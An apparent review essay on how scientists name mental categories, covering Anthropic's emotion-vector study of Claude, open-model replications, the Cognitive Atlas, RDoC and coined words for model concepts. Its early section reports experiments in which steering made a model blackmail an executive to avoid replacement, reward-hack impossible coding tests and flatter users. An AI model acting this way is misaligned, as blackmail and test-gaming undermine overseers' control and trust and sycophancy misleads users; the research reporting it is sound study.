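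They then measured how active each vector was while the model read about each activity. Activity along "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activity along "hostile" had one of −0.74. The researchers then steered, adding a vector to the tokens describing half of the activities and leaving the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If Elo differences have their usual meaning, the probability of choosing an activity that is d points ahead is

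1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would therefore choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect followed the original correlation closely (r = 0.85).

This is good evidence that the model uses the directions in making choices, but weaker evidence that it has anything like a mood. The researchers added the vector to the description of the activity, so they may have made the model represent the activity as blissful. A person can likewise choose a holiday because the brochure makes it look blissful, without feeling blissful at the time.

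### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The most striking results come from two tests of bad behaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a company and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often. In the second, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest method can. It can say that it can't do this, or it can write code that works only for the kind of list used to check it, which is a form of reward hacking. The steering was small, one twentieth of the typical size of the activations.

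| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering toward it. The steering did not always show in the model's writing. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but in the researchers' example of steering toward "desperate", the model cheated in the same even tone as before.

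Steering the model toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and steering it away from these emotions made it harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model politely disagreed without steering, but called the paintings a gift when steered toward "loving".

The label "desperate" adds something to a plainer one, such as "direction 42", because it allows a prediction. Desperate people cut corners, and the steered model did too. Other emotion words would have been worse guides. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone was not the cause. A little added anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, apparently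 because the model had fewer scruples. A reader might explain each result afterward by thinking of a person in that state, but few would have predicted all of them.

### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions, meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to express itself and act in ways modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

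The experiments do address another difference between the representations and human emotions. Someone who has just received terrible news will remain sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They tend to follow the user's emotion during the user's message and the reply's emotion at the start of the reply. Across eight conversations chosen to make these emotions differ, the readings at the two points were almost unrelated (r = 0.11).

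When the researchers looked for separate representations of the user's emotions and Claude's, they instead found one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. The same vectors appeared when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". This resembles "mine" and "theirs" in the Othello model.

A lasting emotional state could still exist in a form the vectors miss. To look for one, the researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A transformer may not need a lasting state, because its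 attention heads can look up an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant.

The study therefore supports calling these directions representations of emotion concepts. Saying that Claude is desperate is a larger claim, because in people the word describes a lasting state that belongs to someone. The researchers respond that the difference may not matter for predicting behaviour. That seems right for a single reply, but over a long task the difference could matter a great deal, since a person's desperation persists until something relieves it, whereas the model's may have to be triggered again by something in its context.

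### Replications in open models

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among the 171 vectors matched human ratings of valence and the second matched ratings of arousal. Several groups have since looked for the same structure in models with public weights, mostly by testing whether those models' vectors are arranged in the same way.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original procedure as closely as possible, including a new set of 205,200 stories by Claude, on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had no training to act as an assistant. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the work to six versions of Gemma 2. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models,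 each of which wrote a set of stories.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2, six versions | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, best layer | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, best layer | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

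Valence appears in every model tested, including those without assistant training. The evidence for arousal is weaker. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 and 0.41 in two models using stories written by Gemma, but neither model exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Hollowell matched the original figure in the 27B base model, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

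Small choices in the method can matter even more. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve small models using one fixed procedure and found that 21 emotions were arranged in much the same way in five of the six model families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. But when Jeong changed details of a method that extracts vectors while a model writes, such as the number of stories and the layer, agreement between two versions of the procedure on the same model fell to 0.02 or 0.03. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree simply because their methods differ. Jeong also found nearly the same arrangement in two models that responded in opposite ways to pushback and instructions, so models with similar arrangements of emotions do not necessarily behave alike.

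Hollowell also found a problem with the labels. Across 47,000 ordinary documents, 52.6 per cent of the 171 vectors peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a code that replaced someone's name. The passages around the peaks were usually emotional, and random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the vectors do carry information about emotion. But a researcher can't find the emotional word in a passage by looking for the strongest activation. Fine distinctions between emotions also disappeared among the strongest activations, where sixteen vectors for kinds of fear largely shared the same passages, many of them about a racing heart.

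A label can even name the wrong thing. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes autoencoder features that ranked first for "excitement" and "boredom" when a model read emotional text. The "excitement" feature promoted words such as "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the "boredom" feature promoted "wait" and "patience". They represented scenes in which people tend to be excited or bored.

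*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether emotion probes detect only emotional vocabulary. A clinical psychologist wrote 96 short scenes without any emotion words, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. Probes on six models distinguished these from neutral scenes perfectly. They were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a text involved when it had no emotion words. Keeman concludes that models have separate mechanisms for detecting emotion and for identifying which emotion it is. The probe results don't establish this, because they are a single dissociation, and telling emotional scenes from neutral ones may just be the easier task. Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of the scenes. This improved identification of the scenes' emotions whichever emotion the copied text expressed,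 which is better evidence for a general signal.

There is less evidence about causes in open models. Neither Hollowell's replication nor that of van der Ben and colleagues included steering. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models. Some changed their tone and stayed coherent, while others repeated themselves or produced garbled text. The result depended mainly on the model's design.

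In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ablated eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. They compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating random directions, adjusted so that both changed the activations by the same amount. Ablating the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than ablating random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the extra loss was under 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues conclude that the directions matter somewhat, but that the effect may come from general information about positive and negative text rather than anything specific to emotion.

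The findings about how the vectors are arranged have therefore held up better than the claims about what they do. The evidence for their effects on blackmail and reward hacking still comes mainly from one model, studied by the company that built it.

### What valence and arousal can tell us

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether valence and arousal are the basic dimensions of emotion, and Barrett's concept of core affect is built from them. There are several reasons not to take their appearance in language models as evidence that they are basic.

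Much of the structure in emotion vectors is present before the model does any processing. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the numbers that each token starts with, before the first layer, and they correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5 in all six Gemma models. The correlation with arousal was below 0.2. Part of the valence axis therefore reflects which words occur together in text. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treated the axes as a check on their method, not as a discovery.

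The human side of the comparison also comes from language. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell used ratings from 1977, when 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. A match shows that models trained on human writing have picked up how people judge emotion words. Valence also applies beyond emotion. As Hollowell notes, Charles Osgood found in the 1950s that people's judgements of word meanings in general varied mainly by how good and how active the things described seemed.

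The vectors also fit more than one theory. In Claude, the two axes accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation, leaving most of it for differences between particular emotions. The same vectors formed ten sensible groups, including one for anger and hostility and another for sadness and grief. A basic emotion theorist could cite the groups and a supporter of core affect could cite the axes, but neither would have strong evidence, because dimension reduction and clustering would have produced axes and ten groups from any data. In Gemma, about a third of the emotions changed groups when Hollowell restarted the clustering from different random numbers.

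Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments labelled by people instead of stories written by AI. They again found a layout that matched human ratings, in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about half the layers of Mistral-7B. The layout was V-shaped, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. They report a similar shape in recordings of electrical activity from human brains. That is closer to what a theory of emotion needs, but we would expect a V wherever strong pleasant and unpleasant feelings both come with high arousal, so the shape is weak evidence about the mechanism.

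The models do show that someone could learn the structure of emotion concepts from text alone. That fits Barrett's view that emotion categories depend on learning and culture. But her theory also requires signals from a body, which language models don't have. A basic emotion theorist would also expect people to write about inherited emotions in much the same way. Researchers still need evidence from bodies and brains to decide between the theories.

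### Rust's defence of the word

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends the functional use of "emotion" by analogy with memory. People have an experience when they remember something, but nobody supposes that a laptop has one when it retrieves a picture. For a laptop, "memory" means only the capacity to store information and use it later. Rust thinks "emotion" can have a functional sense too, and that the Claude study shows something like emotion can exist without feelings. In people, anxiety about an exam leads to studying, and she thinks the model's "desperate" pattern has a similar function when a task is going badly.

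Her evidence that the pattern is useful is weaker than her evidence that it does harm. She cites a session in which "desperate" became active as Claude noticed that it had used much of its token budget. Claude then decided to be efficient. The researchers did not steer the model in that session, so it might have done the same without the pattern. When they did steer, adding "desperate" led to cheating and blackmail.

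The analogy is also incomplete because memory can be described without mentioning people, and functional emotion, as Anthropic defines it, can't. An engineer can check whether a device stores information for later use. Anthropic's definition of a functional emotion refers to how people behave when they have an emotion, but doesn't include what an emotion does, which researchers disagree about even in people. Without a description of what emotions do that is independent of human behavior, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a model lacks functional emotions but still writes emotional text. The steering results help because they connect the representations to choices as well as to tone.

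Rust would prefer Anthropic to use another word to prevent confusion, but says good alternatives are hard to find. LeDoux faced a similar choice with "fear", and kept the word for the feeling while giving the mechanism a new name. Anthropic's researchers instead kept the old word for the mechanism and put "functional" in front of it. That qualifier is easy to leave out, and Rust's own essay sometimes refers simply to "Claude's emotions".

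## Shared dictionaries and new words

LeDoux and Anthropic's researchers each chose their own words for fear and emotion, and nobody else had to adopt them. Other scientists have tried to organise the vocabulary of a whole field, either by agreeing on definitions or by coining words where the existing ones are inadequate.

### How the Cognitive Atlas works

In 2008 Russell Poldrack and colleagues began building the Cognitive Atlas, an online dictionary of mental terms that researchers can edit. By February 2011 the PubMed database listed 2,613 papers that mentioned "working memory" together with brain scans, electrical recordings or brain damage, but researchers used the phrase in at least three senses. Some meant holding information in mind, others meant manipulating it, and those who worked with rats meant remembering something that changed during the task, such as where in a maze the food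 was. A search for "working memory" also missed papers that used "short-term memory" instead.

The Atlas has separate entries for concepts and tasks. A concept is something nobody can observe directly, such as working memory, and a task is an activity that an experimenter gives people. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which is harder when the word "red" appears in blue. Psychologists agree on what the Stroop task is but not on what it measures, so the Atlas treats every link between a task and a concept as a claim that someone has made. Its main relations are these:

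| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of | Declarative memory is a kind of memory. |
| Part of | Memory retrieval is a part of declarative memory. |
| Measured by | Conflict processing is measured by the difference between mismatched and matching words in the Stroop task. |

"Measured by" links a concept to a contrast (a comparison between conditions) rather than to a whole task, because one task can contain several contrasts. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. Comparing longer lists with shorter ones may measure working memory, but comparing test items that were on the list with items that weren't may measure something else. Calling it "the Sternberg working memory task" obscures this difference.

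Poldrack and colleagues knew that psychologists disagree about the basic units of the mind. They thought a single list chosen by a small committee would be useless to anyone who didn't share the committee's views. So each term in the Cognitive Atlas starts with one definition and a place to discuss it, as on Wikipedia. If discussion doesn't resolve a disagreement, the concept can "fork" into several senses, each with its own definition and tasks. "Behavioral inhibition" has forked into two. Users can also dispute a claimed relation, according to *Cognitive Atlas*, an entry in RRID's registry of research tools.

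### The entry for working memory

The founders of the Cognitive Atlas used working memory as an example of a term to split, suggesting separate entries for maintenance, manipulation and "temporal" working memory. The Atlas still has a single entry, which cites one paper, from 1992. Its definition, by an anonymous contributor, begins "active maintenance and flexible updating of goal/task relevant information", which combines the first two senses and leaves out the third.

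Below the definition, the entry lists 24 tasks that contributors say measure working memory. Four are versions of the digit span test, in which people repeat a series of digits, and three are versions of the N-back task. For the standard N-back task, the entry gives a proper contrast (3-back minus 1-back) but also lists each condition separately as a measure. One of the 24 is a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, and the measure given for it is the "Inconsistency Scale", which is designed to detect careless answers.

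The entry also doesn't show how well the tasks agree with one another. It includes both the keep-track task and the N-back task, whose scores correlated at only 0.20 in *Miyake Revisited*. Other entries contain much less. The Cognitive Atlas entry for "primary memory" classifies it as a kind of memory but lists no tasks and no other relations.

### How the Atlas grew

The founders hoped the Atlas would improve literature searches, help researchers label brain scans consistently, and eventually let them test theories of the mind against one another. About six years after the launch, Donoghue, Allon and colleagues reviewed the Atlas's contents in *A (Data-Driven) Cognitive Neuroscience Ontology*.

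| | 2011 | About six years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 708 | 803 |
| Tasks | 196 | 740 |

Nearly half of the concepts had no relation to any other, and fewer than 20 per cent of the concepts accounted for more than 70 per cent of the relations. This was a serious shortfall, because the founders had expected the relations, more than the words, to express what theories of the mind claim. Only 53 people had ever contributed a term or a definition.

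The Atlas has grown little since. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) still counts just over 800 concepts and 700 tasks. BioPortal's *Cognitive Atlas Ontology* dates the last upload of the formal, machine-readable version to February 2021.

Researchers do use the Atlas, mostly through software. *The Experiment Factory*, a collection of ready-made behavioural tests, lets psychologists look up every test said to measure risk seeking, for example. BioPortal's *Cognitive Task Ontology* (2025) connects the Atlas's tasks to a standard set of labels for events in an experiment. Other programs count Atlas terms in scientific papers. *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature* (2019) also counts each mention of a term toward any broader term it is a kind of. If a paper mentions "memory"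 twice and "episodic memory" three times, its count for "memory" is five. A mistaken "kind of" relation would therefore change the results of any study that relied on these counts.

### Ready-made labels for brain maps

Several recent neuroscience papers combine the Atlas with Neurosynth, which has maps for more than 1,000 terms. Many of those terms have nothing to do with the mind, so researchers keep only the ones that also appear in the Atlas. *Transitions between cognitive topographies* (2023) and *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* (2024) each used 123 terms. In *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025), Farahani, Liu and colleagues used 124 to interpret a map of the brain's blood supply. In *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* (2026), Ceballos, Farahani and colleagues used 125 to ask what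 the receptors for a family of signalling molecules might do.

These lists include "attention" and "emotion", which several of the papers call umbrella terms. Yet "attention" and "visual attention" have separate maps, as though they were different functions. A critic could say that a tool meant to support revision has helped entrench the old vocabulary.

The way researchers select terms gives this criticism some support. They keep a term only if it is in the Atlas and common in published articles. Only about 125 of the Atlas's roughly 800 concepts, or 16 per cent, are common enough. If the Atlas's curators had divided working memory as the founders suggested, "working memory (maintenance)" would have no Neurosynth map, because hardly anyone writes that phrase in an article, and the old undivided term would remain. The selection method therefore favours familiar words even where the Atlas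 offers better ones. Researchers in these studies also use the Atlas as a plain list and ignore the relations between its concepts.

But the Atlas probably did not cause the problem. Neurosynth has a map for "attention" because thousands of authors use the word, and researchers choosing terms by hand would very likely have chosen it too. The four papers are also not fully independent evidence of a habit, because Farahani and Ceballos worked on both of the most recent ones, at the same institute in Montreal.

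Researchers who choose their own terms might pick the ones that make their map look interesting. Farahani and colleagues avoided this by using the entire fixed list, though doing so does not remove any bias in the terms themselves.

Researchers also need shared labels to revise categories. If every laboratory uses "working memory" in its own sense, no result can be evidence against the category. Lenartowicz and colleagues could test whether brain activity distinguishes response selection from task switching only because someone had labelled many experiments the same way. Beam and colleagues took part of their vocabulary from the Atlas and still arrived at domains that differed from the experts' list.

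That benefit depends on people using the same dictionary. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues reported in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* (2014) that a search for "memory" on BioPortal, a website that collects scientific vocabularies, returned more than 150 terms from 30 of them. They wrote that the true test of a definition is whether the community adopts it and can draw valid inferences from it.

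By that test, the Atlas has changed little. *Apples and oranges* (2025) reports that studies with the same label still use different contrasts and studies with the same contrast still carry different labels, which is the problem the founders set out to solve. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* (2020) adds that most relations in such atlases come from psychologists' common sense, not from data.

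*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes starting with tasks instead. Researchers would collect every task used to study working memory, then group them by several criteria, such as the tasks' history, the brain activity they produce and how similar experts think they are. Only then would researchers name the groups. In an invented example with five tasks, the result is "working memory maintenance" and "working memory manipulation", two of the three senses that Poldrack and colleagues had wanted to separate in 2011. But the new labels would come with an explicit reason for grouping the tasks that way. However researchers grouped them, they would have to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and different weights could produce different groups.

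### The Research Domain Criteria

The Atlas relied on volunteers, but in psychiatry the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) could offer money. Psychiatrists define most disorders by their symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis may have quite different underlying problems. In 2009 NIMH introduced the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), the framework that Beam and colleagues compared with their own domains. RDoC encourages scientists to study functions such as the response to threat, across diagnoses and along a scale from normal to abnormal.

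More than 200 scientists helped to develop the first version, according to NIMH. It had five domains: negative valence (responses to threat and loss), positive valence (responses to reward), cognition, social processes, and arousal and regulation. The current version, set out in NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs*, adds a sixth, sensorimotor systems. Each domain contains several constructs. NIMH's *RDoC Matrix* gives each construct a row, with columns for genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour, people's own reports and experimental tasks. One row is headed "Acute Threat ("Fear")", which puts the new term first and keeps the folk category in brackets.

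In *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) measured the framework's influence on funding by having GPT-4 Turbo classify the abstracts of 8,897 grants, worth $17.7 billion, that NIMH awarded between 2003 and 2023. Negative valence featured in 35 per cent of the grants and arousal in 4 per cent. The share of grants that cut across diagnoses grew by about 1.1 percentage points a year, while the shares for four of the six domains grew by between 0.2 and 0.5 points a year.

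Perlis concludes that NIMH's promotion of RDoC had the intended effect. The growth in the domains is weak evidence, because the program identified topics, not use of the framework. A study of fear funded in 2003, six years before RDoC existed, would count as negative valence. The growth in research across diagnoses is more convincing, since it was a specific goal of RDoC, though psychiatrists had other reasons to pursue it. These grants led to about 2.4 more publications each than comparable grants, but were less likely to lead to a patent.

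Tests of the categories have given mixed results. *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders* (2022) reports that four of the domains fitted data from patients and healthy people better than a single factor did, but the researchers had to drop some measures of responses to reward to get a good fit. Quah and colleagues did their brain-imaging study in response to complaints that RDoC was too broad or too vague to match the brain's circuits. They found that a model fitted the scans better when it included a general factor shared by all the tasks and split up the cognitive domain.

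RDoC has also had little effect on treatment so far. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (2026) finds no approved treatment explicitly developed on such principles. Its main example is aticaprant, a drug for people who have lost the ability to feel pleasure, a symptom that occurs in several disorders. Researchers could select patients by that symptom in early trials, but for the final trials they lacked an accepted way to measure improvement in it, and regulators still approve drugs for diagnoses.

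NIMH now makes more modest claims about RDoC. *RDoC more than a decade later* compares a 2010 article by the framework's founders, which treated brain circuits as central, with a 2022 article that gives development and environment the same importance as the domains. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (2025) describes the constructs as examples that researchers should revise as data come in. RDoC's record suggests that a funder can change what scientists study much more easily than it can show that its categories are right.

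### Words borrowed in both directions

Naming what AI models do is hard partly because AI research and brain science already share a vocabulary. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Nobre argue in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024) that new disciplines build their technical language partly by borrowing from their neighbours. AI researchers took words such as "learning" and "attention" from psychology, and brain scientists took words such as "encoding" and "processing" from computing. As a result, people describe computers as brains with psychological properties and brains as biological computers. Floridi and Nobre think this causes confusion, but expect technical meanings to adjust as knowledge improves.

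"Attention" in machine learning has an exact formula, so engineers rarely disagree about the computation. But the word encouraged researchers to read attention weights as explanations of a model's output.

Borrowing also makes agreement between the fields less informative. Psychologists describe human memory in terms of storage and retrieval partly because computers store and retrieve things. If an AI researcher then finds that a language model "retrieves" a fact and concludes that the model resembles human memory, some of the resemblance comes from the shared word.

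### The AI Construct Lexis

Some machine learning researchers have begun a shared dictionary of their own, inspired by the Cognitive Atlas. In *AI Construct Lexis*, Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues plan three kinds of entry. Constructs include abilities, such as reasoning, and risks, such as bias. Measurement instruments include benchmarks and user surveys. Behaviours and tasks cover what systems are observed to do, such as pursuing the wrong goal while using a tool. The researchers aim to connect all three in a nomological network, the web of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

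The plan makes an important improvement on the Atlas, where a contributor can simply assert that a task measures a concept. Salaudeen and colleagues want to evaluate whether each instrument captures its construct. That could help with cases such as the box-searching test, which was still called a test of working memory after it stopped requiring models to remember anything.

The project is still under development and so far offers a demonstration network implied by papers from NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Such a network can record what researchers assume about their benchmarks, but if they all label a test "reasoning" without justification, the network will contain the same unjustified label. The Lexis also describes whole systems, so it would not help anyone decide what to call a feature or an attention head.

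### Coining words for machine concepts

Every dictionary described so far starts from words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words won't be enough, because models and people have different concepts. They propose neologisms both for human concepts that people want to teach a model and for a model's concepts that people need to learn. A good neologism would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative.

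The method relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that tokens start with before a model's first layer. Researchers add a token to the vocabulary, for example "~concept", and give it an embedding e. They then collect answers that share some property and pair them with requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer". In its simplest form, training adjusts e to minimise

L(e) = −log P(answer | request containing ~concept)

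averaged over the examples. If the model at first gives an example answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If a change to e raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6. The rest of the model stays frozen. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, an embedding has 2,560 numbers, compared with about four billion in the whole model. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

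As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues trained a "length" word that let them control how long a model's answers were, and a "diversity" word that made its answers vary more when they sampled repeatedly. Both examples show that people can use a new word to control a model. They are weaker evidence that people need new words to understand models, because length and diversity are ordinary human concepts.

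One of the group's early experiments comes closer to a machine's concept. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes a new word trained on very terse, single-sentence answers. The researchers asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the word, a step they call self-verbalisation, and one of its suggestions was "lack". That word also made the model terse, although it had looked like a mistake. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer", the model introduced the recipe and then gave it in five words: "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same request with a 20-word recipe. Hewitt calls "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects a model as the new word does but doesn't mean the same thing to a person.

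Plug-in evaluation means putting a suggested synonym or description back into the prompt. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right, because it measures an effect on the model. Many plausible descriptions would have failed it, and one that people would have rejected passed. But it only checks the behaviour that researchers choose to measure. "Lack" passed a test of length, so it may still differ from the new word in other ways.

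Models can also describe a new word at greater length. After training a word on incorrect answers, the researchers asked Gemma what the word meant. In one reply, Gemma mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. If the training examples were ordinary wrong answers, this description was inaccurate, because a wrong answer can be a complete and fluent sentence.

A neologism may also combine several properties. The terse answers were both short and curt. Gemma's reply was less curt when the researchers asked for a single sentence instead, so the new word evidently represented tone as well as length. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements have the same weakness. Adding short but friendly answers, or long but curt ones, to the word's training examples would show which property it represented.

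Successful training also doesn't prove that the model already had a matching concept. Training finds an input that produces the desired answers, perhaps by acting on several unrelated mechanisms at once. "Lack" is suggestive because Gemma already responded to that English word in this way without being trained on it. To show that the two words work through the same mechanism, researchers would have to ablate the parts of the model that respond to one and see whether the other stops working.

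Words coined in this way are also hard to share. An embedding trained for one model generally doesn't work in another, because the two models arrange their internal representations differently, and people can't read it. To share the concept, researchers have to pass on the examples or describe them, and any description depends on words that people already know.

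## Whether mental categories have to match mechanisms

When neuroscientists split memory into several kinds, they were following a common rule that what people had taken for a single ability should have two names if two mechanisms produce it. The rule seems to let evidence about the brain settle arguments about words. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such evidence can settle them, and some think mental categories need not match mechanisms at all.

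### Three connected problems

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that anyone who applies this rule faces three problems. One of their examples is the ability to use expectations to make sense of a noisy picture. Someone who expects a cat in a dark room, for instance, may recognise it from a vague outline.

The operationalisation problem is how to show that a task measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One study of visual expectation used lines that either formed a shape or were arranged at random. Another used illusory contours, which are edges that people see where there are none. A third used striped patterns that people had learned to associate with particular tones. The results are relevant to one another only if the tasks involve the same ability, which nobody can observe apart from the tasks. An obvious solution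 is to check whether the tasks depend on the same brain mechanism.

That check raises the abstraction problem, the question of how much detail to include when comparing mechanisms. Higher visual areas might suppress the activity they correctly predict, so that only the errors travel onward. Or they might sharpen the expected picture by strengthening the activity that fits it. These count as one mechanism in a general description, because both use predictions to filter out noise, but as two in a more detailed one. With enough detail, every person would have a different mechanism, since no two brains match cell for cell.

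The boundary problem is deciding what counts as part of the mechanism. If the expected picture outcompetes the alternatives, the activity representing those alternatives could be part of the mechanism or one of its background conditions. People could argue in the same way about whether an electromagnet's power supply is part of the magnet.

Neuroscientists usually draw the boundary by comparing a task with a control task and keeping whatever differs. But to choose a control task, they already need a view of what the ability is, which is the question they started with. More scans don't solve this problem, because researchers have to choose tasks for those too.

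Francken and colleagues call this circle the "cycle of kinds", but they don't think it prevents progress. The study with tones and stripes supported sharpening, which gave researchers a reason to prefer the more detailed description for now. The early study of temperature went through a similar cycle, starting with only the feeling of heat. H.M.'s case also fits this account. His operation exposed a division within memory only because Milner tried a task that people already regarded as learning.

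### Revising or replacing the categories

The best argument for revising categories to fit mechanisms is that mechanisms help predict what will happen in new situations. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered arithmetic problems correctly by watching for slight movements of the questioner's head. Anyone who put Hans in the same category as a schoolchild would have expected him to succeed with the questioner out of sight. However, his failures when he couldn't see the questioner revealed his method, so researchers don't always have to look inside a system to find such a difference.

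Francken and colleagues favour the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of kinds, in which the members of a kind share both their typical behaviour and the mechanisms that explain it. On this view, scientists should split a kind when they find a difference in behaviour or mechanism that improves their predictions. This partly answers the abstraction problem, because researchers can stop adding detail when it no longer helps them predict anything they care about, but they still have to decide which predictions matter.

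Others would rather start again, since correcting individual categories will not be enough if the whole inherited list is wrong. In 2021 Luiz Pessoa, Loreta Medina and Ester Desfilis proposed dropping the standard mental terms and building new categories from complex, natural behaviour. György Buzsáki wants neuroscientists to begin with what brain circuits do, instead of looking for the brain's counterparts to inherited words.

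The old mental terms are hard to abandon, however. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell describes a 2017 study that found four networks in scans of people at rest. The analysis used no mental terms, but the researchers then drew on earlier studies to name the networks "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual". This objection applies less to a list based on natural behaviour, because anyone can see an animal flee without knowing what it feels. Researchers would still have to decide when two escapes count as the same behaviour. Gessell thinks it is too early to judge such projects, but considers them the best hope of finding a true ontology if there is one.

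### Reasons for a mismatch

Some philosophers think psychology can keep its own categories whatever neuroscientists discover. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets become magnetic in different ways, but they all attract iron, so someone sorting scrap metal needs only one word for them. Similarly, if people held phone numbers in mind by different mechanisms but all lost them when distracted, the term "working memory" would still support a useful generalisation.

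Churchland's alchemists show the danger of this view, because a functional definition can protect almost any category from refutation. Clever Hans shows another danger, because behaviour that is similar under familiar conditions can differ under new ones. Defenders of psychology's independence can meet both objections by requiring categories to predict untested behaviour and giving up those that fail.

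Khalidi expects a mismatch for a different reason. He argues that psychologists identify some mental functions partly by their causal history and environment, which a brain scan does not record. Suppose one person remembers a childhood party and another vividly imagines one. Their brains might be in very similar states, but only the first person's state was caused by a real party. That difference matters more to a court deciding whether to trust a witness than to someone predicting what either person will say next, because what they say depends on the brain's present state.

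Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright (2022) defend pluralism, the view that different purposes can call for different categories. A doctor predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease may need to divide memory differently from a scientist studying how neurons hold a list of digits. Francken and colleagues accept a version of pluralism in which categories must still correspond to real causes. This version fits the fact that two ways of using visual predictions can reasonably count as one mechanism or two. But a pluralist can defend any category by finding a purpose for it, so pluralists should say in advance what a category is for and what result would count against it.

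### Grouping by task or by origin

Jolien Francken's method is a practical form of pluralism. It groups tasks by several criteria and only then names the groups. In *How to build a cognitive ontology*, she looks for categories of intermediate size. "Memory" is too broad, but a category containing only the N-back task would be too narrow to generalise from. She considers a category valid if researchers can justify grouping its tasks for their purpose.

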